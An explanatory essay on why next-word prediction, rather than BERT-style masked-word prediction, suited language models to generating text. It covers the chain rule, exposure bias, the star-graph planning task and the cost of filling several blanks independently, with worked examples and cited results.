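# Why next-word prediction, rather than masked-word prediction, suited language models to writing text

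## Two ways to learn from unlabelled text

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Today's language models are neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers little by little until the model's predictions fit a large body of example text. The text needs no human labels, because a training program hides a word, the model assigns a probability to every candidate, and the hidden word is the correct answer.

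Two forms of this exercise competed from 2018 on. OpenAI's GPT learned by next-word prediction (also called causal or autoregressive language modelling), in which the model predicts each word from the words before it. Google's BERT learned by masked-word prediction (also called masked language modelling), in which the model fills in missing words from the words on both sides. For both models, this was the first stage of training, known as pretraining. Fine-tuning, a second and much shorter stage, used labelled examples to adapt the model to a particular task. BERT beat GPT on the language tests of 2018, but the best-known models that write text today are next-word predictors. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral as examples.

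### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Before a model reads a text, a separate program splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary had 30,000 tokens. GPT's started with single characters and grew through 40,000 merges, each of which joined a frequent pair into a new token. Writers on the subject often say "word" when they mean "token".

For each prediction, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into a probability distribution, a set of positive numbers that sum to 1. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", their model gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities of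 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Training compares these probabilities with the token that occurred in the text. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If "all" comes next, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If "that" comes next, it is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and one that spread its probability evenly over 30,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.3. The training program averages the loss over all the tokens it scores and adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the average.

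Researchers often report the exponential of that average, the perplexity. GPT reached a perplexity of 18.4 on its corpus of books, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 18 equally likely tokens. The smaller version of BERT reached 3.99 on text held out from training. The two figures are not comparable, because BERT predicted each missing token from the words on both sides, and the texts and vocabularies also differed.

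### Attention in one direction or both

GPT and BERT are both transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers developed in 2017. A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text and revises these vectors layer by layer. Within a layer, the attention step lets each position draw on information from the others. The network computes a score for every pair of positions, converts the scores into weights with softmax, and adds up that information in proportion to the weights.

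Causal attention restricts this step. Before applying softmax, the network sets the score for every later position to minus infinity, so that its weight becomes zero and each position uses only itself and the positions before it. The name is common but misleading, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, because the method has little to do with the study of causes. Bidirectional attention omits the restriction but is otherwise computed the same way, as Jurafsky and Martin show.

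Researchers use "mask" both for the blanks in BERT's input text and for the causal restriction in GPT, which stops each position from using information from later positions. GPT therefore has "masked self-attention" although it never does masked-word prediction.

### One sentence through both recipes

Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, explain masking with the sentence "The early bird catches the worm". We use the same sentence here and treat each word as one token.

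A next-word model makes a prediction at every position. It predicts "the" from a marker that opens the text, "early" from "the", "bird" from "the early", and so on until it predicts "worm" from the five words before it. Six tokens give six predictions, each with its own loss. The model can compute all six in a single pass because causal attention stops the vector at "early", for example, from including information from "bird" or any later word. A wrong prediction does not affect the later ones, because during training the model receives the true preceding text at each position, not its own output.

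Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper that introduced GPT, write the objective as maximising the sum

Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

where uᵢ is the token at position *i* and *k* is the number of earlier tokens the model can take into account. Maximising this sum is the same as minimising the total cross-entropy loss. Their network had 12 layers and read sequences of 512 tokens from BooksCorpus, a collection of over 7,000 unpublished books. They chose books for their long stretches of continuous text, from which a model can learn to use distant context.

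*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) trains a model to predict words hidden from a text. The training program picks 15% of the positions at random. In a sentence of six tokens that is about one on average, but suppose it picks two, "early" and "worm". The model then receives "The ___ bird catches the ___", with a special mask token in each gap. It must predict both missing words from the four visible ones, so for "early" it can use "the" on the left and "bird catches the" on the right. The loss is the average over the two masked positions. The other four contribute no loss, which is one reason BERT learned slightly more slowly at first than a left-to-right model would.

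The mask token never appears in fine-tuning texts, so Devlin and colleagues used it to replace only 80% of the selected tokens. They replaced another 10% with random tokens, which could produce a sentence like "The early bird catches the apple", and left the last 10% unchanged. The model had to predict the original token in every case. Because any visible word might be a replacement, the model had to keep a useful representation of all of them. The random replacements affected only 1.5% of all tokens, too few to do much harm.

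The exact proportions mattered little. On a test of logical relations between sentences, a version that always used the mask token scored 84.3 after fine-tuning, against 84.2 for the mixture. The mixture did help, scoring 94.9 against 94.0, when Devlin and colleagues froze the network and used its vectors as inputs to another model that identified names in text.

A bidirectional model needs the blanks. If it were trained on next-word prediction, the correct answer at "early" would be "bird", and the model could read "bird" directly from the next position, so it would learn only to copy.

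Even if each position is barred from reading the word it has to predict, it can still get information about that word through other positions, because the network has several layers. In the first layer, the position of "catches" takes in information from "bird". In the second, the position that has to predict "bird" reads the vector at "catches", which now contains that information. This is how, as Devlin and colleagues write, each word could indirectly "see itself". A blank removes the word before the first layer, so no other position can read it and pass it on. Causal attention prevents the leak by stopping each position from reading anything to its right. Hence Xiao and Zhu describe next-word prediction as a special case of masking in which the whole right-hand context is hidden.

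### Why BERT looked like the better choice in 2018

Both teams pretrained on raw text mainly to get more out of small labelled datasets, not to build a machine that writes. Devlin and Chang (2018) explain in *Open Sourcing BERT* that most datasets for a specific language task held only a few thousand or a few hundred thousand labelled examples. After pretraining GPT, Radford and colleagues added one output layer and fine-tuned the model on tasks such as classification and question answering. It improved on the best previous results in 9 of 12 tasks.

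For tasks like these, the whole text is available from the start, and a model gains nothing by ignoring the context on one side of each word. Devlin and Chang give the example "I accessed the bank account". A left-to-right model has to represent "bank" before it sees "account", which shows what kind of bank it is. The problem is worse in SQuAD, a test in which the model must mark where the answer to a question begins and ends in a Wikipedia passage. BERT scores each token as a possible start or end, which is hard to do well without knowing what follows the token.

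The main results favoured BERT. Its smaller version, which Devlin and colleagues built to the same size as GPT, averaged 79.6 on the GLUE collection of language-understanding tests, compared with 75.1 for GPT. On SQuAD, a group of larger BERT models reached an F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, of 93.2, compared with 91.2 for humans.

That comparison with GPT could not isolate the effect of masked-word prediction, because the models differed in other ways. BERT had trained on about 3.3 billion words, compared with GPT's 800 million, and with batches four times as large. It was also trained to predict whether one passage really followed another. Devlin and colleagues therefore ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system to measure its contribution. They trained a left-to-right model on BERT's data with BERT's settings and compared it with a masked-word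 model, leaving out the additional task for both.

| Test | What the model has to do | Masked-word | Left-to-right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | Say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| QNLI (accuracy) | Say whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| MRPC (accuracy) | Say whether two sentences mean the same | 86.5 | 77.5 |
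| SST-2 (accuracy) | Say whether a film review is positive | 92.6 | 92.1 |
| SQuAD (F1) | Mark the answer in a passage | 87.9 | 77.8 |

The masked-word model scored higher on every task, but the gap was under two points on MNLI, QNLI and SST-2. It was large only on SQuAD and on MRPC, which had about 3,600 training examples.

In a follow-up experiment, Devlin and colleagues put a small untrained network that reads in both directions on top of the left-to-right model and fine-tuned the two together. The SQuAD score rose from 77.8 to 84.9, closing about 7 points of the 10-point gap. So most of the gap probably came from the model's inability to look to the right while doing the task, and less of it from what pretraining had failed to teach. The addition did not help on the other four tests, and it lowered the MRPC score to 75.7.

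In *Which \*BERT?*, a survey of the models that followed, Xia, Wu and Van Durme (2020) call bidirectionality the key to beating one-directional models on a large set of language-understanding tests. They note that large next-word models also did impressively on such tests and could still generate text.

More recent work broadly supports this picture but complicates it. *Seq vs Seq* (2025), which compares matched pairs of models, finds masked-word prediction stronger for classification and document retrieval, and next-word prediction stronger for generation. Further training on the opposite objective did not make up the difference. But *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), which compares models of the same architecture and size, finds that training on next-word prediction and then masked-word prediction is a data-efficient way to build strong representations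 of text. Next-word prediction evidently also teaches much that is useful for reading.

### Objective, attention pattern and architecture

In the 2018 ablation, the left-to-right model differed from BERT in both its training task and its attention, which was causal instead of bidirectional. The scores cannot show how much each difference mattered. Discussions of BERT and GPT often confuse these two differences with a third, the division of models into encoders and decoders.

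The objective is the prediction task a model is trained to perform. The attention pattern determines which other positions in the text each position can draw information from. The architecture is the arrangement of the network's parts. An encoder turns the input into one vector per token, a decoder produces new tokens one after another, and an encoder-decoder joins the two. The original transformer was an encoder-decoder. BERT kept the encoder and GPT kept the decoder, but according to Devlin and colleagues, GPT and the smaller BERT had nearly identical architectures apart from their attention patterns.

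Researchers have since recombined these choices. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) starts from Google's Gemma models, which were trained with causal attention, and tries both causal and bidirectional attention when fine-tuning them for tasks other than writing. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) includes a decoder with a modified mask, which reads the given text in both directions and only the continuation from left to right. *CM3* (2022) moves spans of a document to its end during training, so that a left-to-right model learns to fill each gap after reading the text on both sides of it. Masked-word prediction works in encoder-decoders as well as in encoders, which is why Xiao and Zhu consider it insufficient to sort training tasks by architecture.

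The choice of attention depends partly on the training objective. Predicting the next word at every position requires causal attention, because otherwise the model would have access to the words it has to predict. Masked-word prediction could also use causal attention, but the model would then lose the context to the right of each blank, which masking was meant to let it use.

All five tests in the ablation require the model to give a label or a location in a text, not to write. A footnote in the BERT paper does mention writing. It explains that the version with bidirectional attention is often called a Transformer encoder, and the left-context version a decoder "since it can be used for text generation". A left-to-right model writes by drawing a token from its distribution, adding it to the text and repeating. An encoder returns as many vectors as it receives tokens, so it cannot extend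 a text on its own. But a user could give BERT a row of blanks to fill one at a time, and it would have the advantage of seeing both sides of each blank. The encoder's fixed length alone therefore does not explain why the models that write grew out of next-word prediction.

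## How next-word prediction gives a probability to a whole sentence

A program that writes text needs a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible whole text, with the probabilities adding up to 1. A separate list of likely words for each position isn't enough, because the words also have to fit one another. Next-word prediction provides a joint distribution because the probability of any text is the product of its next-word probabilities. Training on next-word prediction therefore raises the probability that the model gives to the whole texts in its training data. A program that draws one word after another from the model's predictions then produces each whole text with exactly its joint probability.

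### The chain rule

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this repeatedly to a text of tokens x₁ to x_T gives the chain rule:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Each factor is a conditional distribution, the probabilities of one token's possible values given all the tokens before it. Xiao and Zhu begin their account of large language models with this formula, which holds for every distribution over texts. It does not assume that a token is independent of distant ones, though a particular model may add that assumption. GPT could read only 512 tokens at a time, so in a longer text it had to treat each token as independent of anything further back. The product of its factors was still a valid distribution, but it could not represent links over longer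 distances.

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ possible texts of 20 tokens, too many to store a probability for each. The formula lets a model compute the probability of any one of them from its next-token probabilities. An energy-based model, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) describes it, gives each whole text a positive score, which must be divided by the sum of the scores of all possible texts to become a probability. A next-word model never has to compute that sum, because softmax makes the probabilities at each step add up to 1, and so the probabilities of all texts of a given length also add up to 1. When we add the probabilities of texts that differ only in their last token, the last factor sums to 1 and drops out. We can then repeat this for each earlier token, back to the first.

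### A language of three words

Consider a language with the words "birds", "sing" and "loudly", and a fourth token that marks the end of the text. Each row of the table gives a model's next-token probabilities after a certain beginning. (A real softmax would give tiny positive numbers in place of the zeros.)

| Text so far | birds | sing | loudly | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
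| birds | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| sing | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| birds sing | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| sing loudly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| birds sing loudly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rows for "sing" and "birds sing" differ although both end in the same word, because the model takes the whole beginning into account. Multiplying along each path gives the probabilities of the five possible texts, which add up to 1: 0.27 for "birds", 0.378 for "birds sing", 0.252 for "birds sing loudly", 0.05 for "sing" and 0.05 for "sing loudly".

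Suppose the training data contain the text "birds sing". The model makes three predictions, since the end marker counts as a token. The losses are −ln 0.9 = 0.105 for "birds", −ln 0.7 = 0.357 for "sing", and −ln 0.6 = 0.511 for the end marker. Their sum is 0.973, which is also −ln 0.378, the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole text. The two are always equal because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Lowering the next-word loss therefore raises the probability that the model gives to whole training texts, which statisticians call the likelihood.

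He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, carry this a step further. They show that minimising the expected loss is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model:

D = average over texts from the data of log [ P_data(text) / P_model(text) ]

This quantity is zero only if the two distributions match. The model writes by sampling from the same P_model, so a perfect score on next-word prediction would also mean perfect imitation in writing.

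A model with a nearly perfect loss can still sometimes write nonsense. Suppose a model copies the data's distribution 95% of the time and produces nonsense the other 5%. Its loss, summed over a whole text, is higher than the best possible by only −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. The loss heavily penalizes a model for ruling out texts that people do write, but only lightly for allowing some that they never would.

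### Drawing a sentence, and knowing when to stop

To write in the toy language, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each token. In the top row of the table, "birds" covers the range from 0 to 0.9, so a draw of 0.42 gives "birds". In the row for "birds", "sing" covers 0 to 0.7, so a draw of 0.55 gives "sing". In the row for "birds sing", "loudly" covers 0 to 0.4 and the end marker covers the rest, so a draw of 0.81 ends the text. The chance of this series of choices is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378, which is the joint probability of "birds sing", so a thousand runs would produce the sentence about 378 times. The program never has to revise a word, and its output is an exact sample from the model's distribution, even if the model is poor.

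This holds only if the program picks each token with the probability the model gives it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so here it would write "birds sing" every time. Other programs divide the model's scores by a number, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens.

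In the example, the probabilities of the end marker determine how often the model produces texts of each length, so the length is not set in advance. Texts have one word 32% of the time, two words 42.8% of the time and three words 25.2% of the time. Without the end marker, the probabilities of all one-word texts would add up to 1, and so would those of all two-word texts, so there would be no single distribution over texts of every length.

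If a language has no longest sentence, a model could in principle keep writing for ever. But if the end marker always has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, the probability that the model is still writing after *n* tokens is at most 0.999ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. In practice, programs usually stop at the end marker or at a maximum length, as Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) describe in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*.

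### Why left to right

The chain rule works in any order. In the toy language, a text ends in "sing" with probability 0.378 + 0.05 = 0.428. Given that ending, the word before it is "birds" with probability 0.378 / 0.428, or 0.883. Nothing ever comes before "birds", so the text starts there, and its probability is 0.428 × 0.883, which is 0.378 again. The tokens of a six-token text can be predicted in 720 different orders, all of which give the same product, and some later models use this by predicting tokens in random order.

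Probability theory therefore gives no reason to prefer left-to-right order, but that order suits prompting, because a user normally supplies the beginning of a text and wants the rest. If the beginning is "birds", a left-to-right model directly gives the probabilities for what comes next, 0.7 for "sing" and 0.3 for the end of the text. A right-to-left model would have to find every text that starts with "birds" and add up their probabilities, 0.27 + 0.378 + 0.252, before it could calculate the same distribution. This is easy with three texts, but a real vocabulary allows far too many to add up.

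People also mostly write from beginning to end. They introduce a person before writing "she" and ask a question before answering it, which may make each word easier to predict from what precedes it than from what follows. Any such advantage would be in how easily a model learns, though, and for some material another order works better. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained a small GPT-style model on sums of three-digit numbers. It learned from fewer examples when they wrote the digits of the answer in reverse. The leading digit can depend on carries from all the others, so in the usual order the model has to predict it before it has produced the digits that determine those carries.

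### True text in training, the model's own text in writing

GPT was trained with teacher forcing, which means that it received the true preceding text during training. When a model writes, it receives its own earlier output instead. This difference may cause exposure bias, where a model trained only to continue human text does badly at continuing its own.

Exact sampling does not rule this out, because the sample is faithful to the model's distribution and not necessarily to human writing. Training weights each beginning by how often it occurs. Of a thousand texts in the toy language, about a hundred start with "sing", and the model would have to learn that row from those hundred. A beginning that contains a strange word may not occur at all, so training does little to correct the predictions there. When the model is writing, one strange token can lead it to such a beginning, where another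 is more likely. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) accordingly treats exposure bias as a problem of generalisation. Some training methods try to reduce it by mixing other tokens into the true text. In scheduled sampling, for example, the model sometimes receives its own predictions during training. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) points out that exposure bias results from how the model is trained, whereas some other flaws are properties of the model itself.

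If each token is wrong with probability ε, a text of *n* tokens is free of errors with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, only about 13% of 200-token texts would be free of errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts that the computer scientist Yann LeCun made this argument about large language models in 2023. Long texts can still be free of errors if ε is low enough. For a 90% chance of 10,000 correct tokens, ε would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

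The formula also depends on assumptions that often fail. *Beyond Exponential Decay* objects that it is accurate only if errors are independent, while a transformer can take its whole earlier output into account and may become more accurate at some points in a text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which studies how quickly the chance of an acceptable output falls with length, states another assumption, that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This is reasonable for a password, where one wrong character makes the whole password wrong, but much less so for an essay, where many different words would do, or for a calculation in which the writer can notice and correct a mistake.

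A study by He and colleagues tested directly whether errors build up as a model writes. A transformer trained on Wikipedia articles continued both text written by people and text it had written itself. If errors built up, the continuations of its own text should have been worse, and increasingly so as that text grew longer. On several automatic measures, the difference was around 1% or less and did not grow as the text went from 20 to 60 tokens. Human raters found a difference of about 1% in quality and 3% in how well the continuation fitted the text before it, again with no clear growth. Shuffling the words of the human text did more harm, lowering one score by 6% to 10%, but the model's output recovered as it kept writing.

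Arora and colleagues found the opposite with the smallest version of GPT-2, GPT's successor, whose errors did build up. They gave it the first 50 tokens of passages from Wikipedia and let it write up to 512. They used a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the true distribution. The total error would grow in proportion to length if errors did not build up, and with the square of the length in the worst case. The measured growth was close to the square. With ordinary sampling, the total error was 39% higher than it would have been without build-up, and with greedy decoding it was 61% higher. Greedy decoding also made the model repeat itself, in one case writing the same sentence again and again. Perplexity did not reveal these problems, because it correlated almost perfectly with the average error on true text (0.9997) but only loosely with the error during writing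 (0.40).

The figure for greedy decoding is weak evidence about teacher forcing alone, because greedy text is not a sample from the distribution the model was trained to fit. The 39% figure is a fairer measure, but it depends on a stand-in that may be unreliable on strange text. He and colleagues looked mainly at short passages, and they concede that a model that ignored all context would pass their test. Their result makes a rapid collapse unlikely for sampled text, but it does not rule out a slower drift over hundreds of tokens. Both teams used models that are small by today's standards.

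The effect also seems to depend on the material. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) finds considerable losses when a model has to build on its own predictions of audio tokens, but notes that the problem may be minor for text. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) trains a small model of images and text to imitate a larger one, and finds that the gap between errors in training and errors in writing widens as the output gets longer.

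### A task that teacher forcing fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan think there is a deeper problem than compounding errors. The argument about compounding errors is based on the assumption that training produces a model whose predictions are nearly always right, so the only concern is how small errors add up. Another program could deal with such errors by checking each step and going back when necessary. That would not help if the model had never learned to make good predictions, and they designed a task to show that this can happen.

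The model has to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several separate paths lead outwards from one central point. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal. For example:

2→5, 7→3, 9→4, 7→8, 3→9, 8→2; start 7, goal 5

The answer is 7, 8, 2, 5. It is easy to find by working backwards, because only 2 leads to 5, only 8 leads to 2, and 7 leads to 8. Working forwards, only the choice between 3 and 8 requires thought.

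Under teacher forcing, the model receives "7, 8" when it has to predict 2, so it can find the one connection that starts with 8 and copy the number after the arrow. It can get 5 from 2 in the same way, without any information about the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

Once the model has learned the trick, these later tokens no longer push it towards the backward method. Only the first choice still requires that method, and it is hard to learn from. The model has to carry out a chain of backward steps internally to get it right, and a chain with one wrong step does no better than a guess. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations to search, with almost no sign of progress before the right one. Bachmann and Nagarajan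 argue, without a formal proof, that the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps. Their argument assumes, among other things, that partly correct chains give no useful signal.

They trained three models on 200,000 graphs of each shape: a small GPT-style transformer, a larger GPT-2 already pretrained on ordinary text, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. Then they tested each model on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of correct paths for the larger GPT-2.

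| Paths × points per path | Guessing | Normal training | Answer hidden from input | Answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 × 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 × 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 × 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 × 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With normal training, all three models did no better than guessing, although in most cases they had learned to reproduce the training answers perfectly. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step, the models followed that path to its end over 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal, except on the graphs with 20 paths. When they supplied the correct first step, the small transformer completed the path reliably even at a length of 40. The errors happened at the first step and did not build up along the way.

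Two changes to the training support this explanation. In one, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer in the model's input with meaningless tokens, so that it had to predict every step from the graph alone and could no longer use the trick. The larger GPT-2 then solved three of the five shapes, learning the steps nearest the goal first, but could not learn the other two. The models without pretraining failed on almost everything. In the other change, they had the model give the path from goal to start. This is still next-word prediction with teacher forcing, and it brought nearly all the models close to 100% accuracy.

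The chain rule still holds in this example. The correct factor for the first step exists and gives the number 8 a probability of 1. A model with that factor would have a loss of zero at that step on every new graph, while one that guesses among five paths has an average loss of ln 5, or 1.61. The right solution therefore still has the lowest next-word loss, but training, which changes the parameters little by little, does not reach it. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-word objective.

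### How far the result reaches

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories pose a similar problem. An author may plan a twist before writing the scenes that prepare for it, but a model given those scenes can predict the twist without learning to plan one. They did not test this idea or try very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

The most thorough reply comes from Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, who trained small transformers with causal attention on a constant supply of new graphs, so that memorising answers was no help. The original task remained unlearnable, even with only nine points in the graph. But several small changes made it learnable with next-word prediction and teacher forcing:

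- hiding or replacing some of the answer's tokens in the input;
- choosing the goal from anywhere along a path, and not only from its end;
- training on paths of different lengths;
- training on certain branching trees and testing on the star.

According to Frydenlund, these changes all work because they give the model easier versions of the problem to learn from. If the goal is two steps from the start, for instance, the model only needs to trace a short path. The model learns the task even with some changes that leave the shortcut available, so the shortcut cannot be the whole explanation.

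Part of the difficulty also comes from causal attention, which lets each position draw only on what precedes it. In a shuffled list, the connection the model needs next may come before or after the one it has just used. When Frydenlund listed each path's connections in order, though still mixed with those of other paths, models learned the task without further help. Frydenlund had earlier found that encoders, which can read in both directions, could solve small graphs.

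Frydenlund concludes that the case against next-word prediction as a way to learn planning is unfounded, or at least extremely limited. The evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that next-word training can learn the task but has not been shown to learn such tasks efficiently. None of the remedies kept working as the graphs grew, and the experiments went no further than five paths or 15 points per path.

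Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in a different way in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. On star graphs with two paths, the accuracy of next-word training stayed at 50% however much data they added. Next-word training did improve with more data and larger models on trees that branch at every point, where knowing the previous step does not reveal the next. Training the model to predict several tokens ahead still did better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited.

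Other researchers have solved the star-graph task by changing what the model learns to predict. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also trains the model to predict its own next internal state, and reports success rates close to 100%. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) adds the order of later tokens as a target, and only this method, among those it tested, solved stars of five paths with five points each. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) let the model run several internal steps ahead before it outputs a token, which improved results on mazes and Sudoku.

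Models that fill in blanks have an advantage on this task because they don't have to start at the front. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) finds that such models reach nearly perfect accuracy on stars with five paths, while a next-word model does no better than guessing. One successful run filled in the path from right to left.

A next-word model can get the same benefit if it first writes the path backwards, as intermediate steps, and then gives the answer in the usual order. Frydenlund found this trivial for models to learn, since each step follows from the one before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan also recommend training on intermediate steps, but they do not know what those steps would be for a story.

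## Why a masked-word model does not define one probability for a sentence

A next-word model's predictions multiply into one probability for every text, but a masked-word model's predictions do not, for two reasons. When several words are missing, the model predicts each one independently, so the words may not fit together. When only one word is missing, this problem disappears, but the predictions for different gaps can contradict each other. Perfect training would remove the contradictions, but the model would still predict several missing words independently.

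### Two blanks at once

Suppose that half of a traveller's flights go to New York and half to Los Angeles, and that a masked-word model has to complete "I flew to ___ ___". If it has learned perfectly, it gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each in the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second. But a program that fills both blanks at once draws each word independently, so half of its sentences name a city that doesn't exist, such as "New Angeles".

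| City | True probability | Both blanks at once | One word after the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Los Angeles | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| New Angeles | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Los York | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

A next-word model avoids this because it predicts the second word after the program has drawn the first. Once the text contains "New", the probability of "York" is 1.

More training would not help the masked-word model, because BERT's loss scores each blank separately. When both words of "New York" are missing, the two losses are −ln P(New) and −ln P(York), and each probability depends only on "I flew to". The average loss is lowest when the model gives every word a probability of 0.5, for a total of 2 ln 2, or 1.39. A next-word model can reach a total of ln 2, or 0.69, because the second word is certain once the first is known. The masked-word model produces a separate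 list of probabilities for each blank, and two separate lists cannot show that "York" goes with "New".

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, raised this objection to BERT with the text "New York is a city". If "New" and "York" are both missing, BERT's objective is

log P(New | is a city) + log P(York | is a city)

A model that predicts "New" and then "York", as Yang and colleagues' model does, has log P(York | New, is a city) as the second term of its training objective. Yang and colleagues say that BERT still learns how each of the two words relates to "city", but learns nothing from this example about how "New" and "York" relate to each other.

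The model can still learn the link between "New" and "York" from other examples. Training hides only 15% of the positions, so "New" is visible about 85% of the time when "York" is hidden, and fine-tuning texts usually have no blanks at all. Predicting hidden words independently does much more harm in writing, where a program that starts from a row of blanks has to fill many neighbouring positions.

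Choosing the most probable word for each blank, rather than drawing at random, does not solve the problem either. Suppose the traveller goes to Los Angeles 40% of the time, New York 35% and New Orleans 25%. The most probable first word is "New", at 60%, and the most probable second word is "Angeles", at 40%. The program would always write "New Angeles", even though its probabilities for each blank are correct.

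Large recent models have the same weakness when they fill several blanks in one step. Masked diffusion models are a later kind of generator that writes by filling in blanks. In *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026) gave one of these models a prompt that allowed only "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars" as the answer. The most probable result was "Harry Wars" when the model filled both blanks at once, but it produced "Harry Potter" when it filled them one at a time.

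### How much independence costs

Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, proved a lower limit on the damage. They measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same distance between data and model that next-word training reduces. If a program fills a set of blanks in one step, the divergence cannot fall below the total correlation of the missing words:

C = H(y₁) + H(y₂) + … + H(yₙ) − H(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)

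Here H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, given the visible text. With two equally likely cities, each blank has one bit of uncertainty, and so does the pair, because the first word determines the second. The total correlation is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, or 0.69 in natural logarithms, which equals the gap between the two losses above. No model that fills the blanks at once can get below this limit, and a model with exact predictions for every blank reaches it. Filling the blanks in more steps lowers the limit, which is zero if the program fills one blank at a time.

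The error from predicting words separately depends heavily on the text, as Kang and colleagues show with operations on lists. Copying a list introduces no error, since the input determines every word of the output. Replacing one item, chosen at random, introduces at most about 1.44 bits of error, however long the list is. Shuffling a list is much worse, because each item may appear only once and separate predictions cannot enforce that. If an ideal model shuffles five items in one step, the chance of a valid result is 5!/5⁵, or 3.8%. If it fills two positions per step, the chance is about 25% for a list of ten and shrinks as the list grows. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA 1.5, a masked diffusion model, on these tasks, and its accuracy followed the formulas.

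Ordinary sentences lie in between. In "The early ___ catches the ___", the visible words almost determine both blanks, so treating them as independent does little harm. Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, measured how much this assumption matters for BERT. They used sentences from SNLI, a dataset for testing logical relations between sentences, and XSUM, a collection of news summaries. In each sentence they hid two words, either adjacent or at random positions, and computed the probability of the correct pair in two ways.

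One method multiplied BERT's separate predictions for the two blanks. The other used BERT's predictions for one blank at a time. It put every word of the vocabulary in the first position and recorded BERT's probabilities for the second, then did the same in the other direction, which took over 28,000 runs per sentence. An algorithm from statistics then found the joint distribution over the two words that most closely matched all these predictions. The table gives the perplexity per token, where lower is better.

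| Model and text | Adjacent words, independent | Adjacent words, closest joint | Random positions, independent | Random positions, closest joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SNLI | 74.7 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 12.7 |
| BERT-base, XSUM | 39.3 | 8.4 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| BERT-large, SNLI | 104.1 | 15.6 | 18.6 | 10.1 |
| BERT-large, XSUM | 103.9 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 4.1 |

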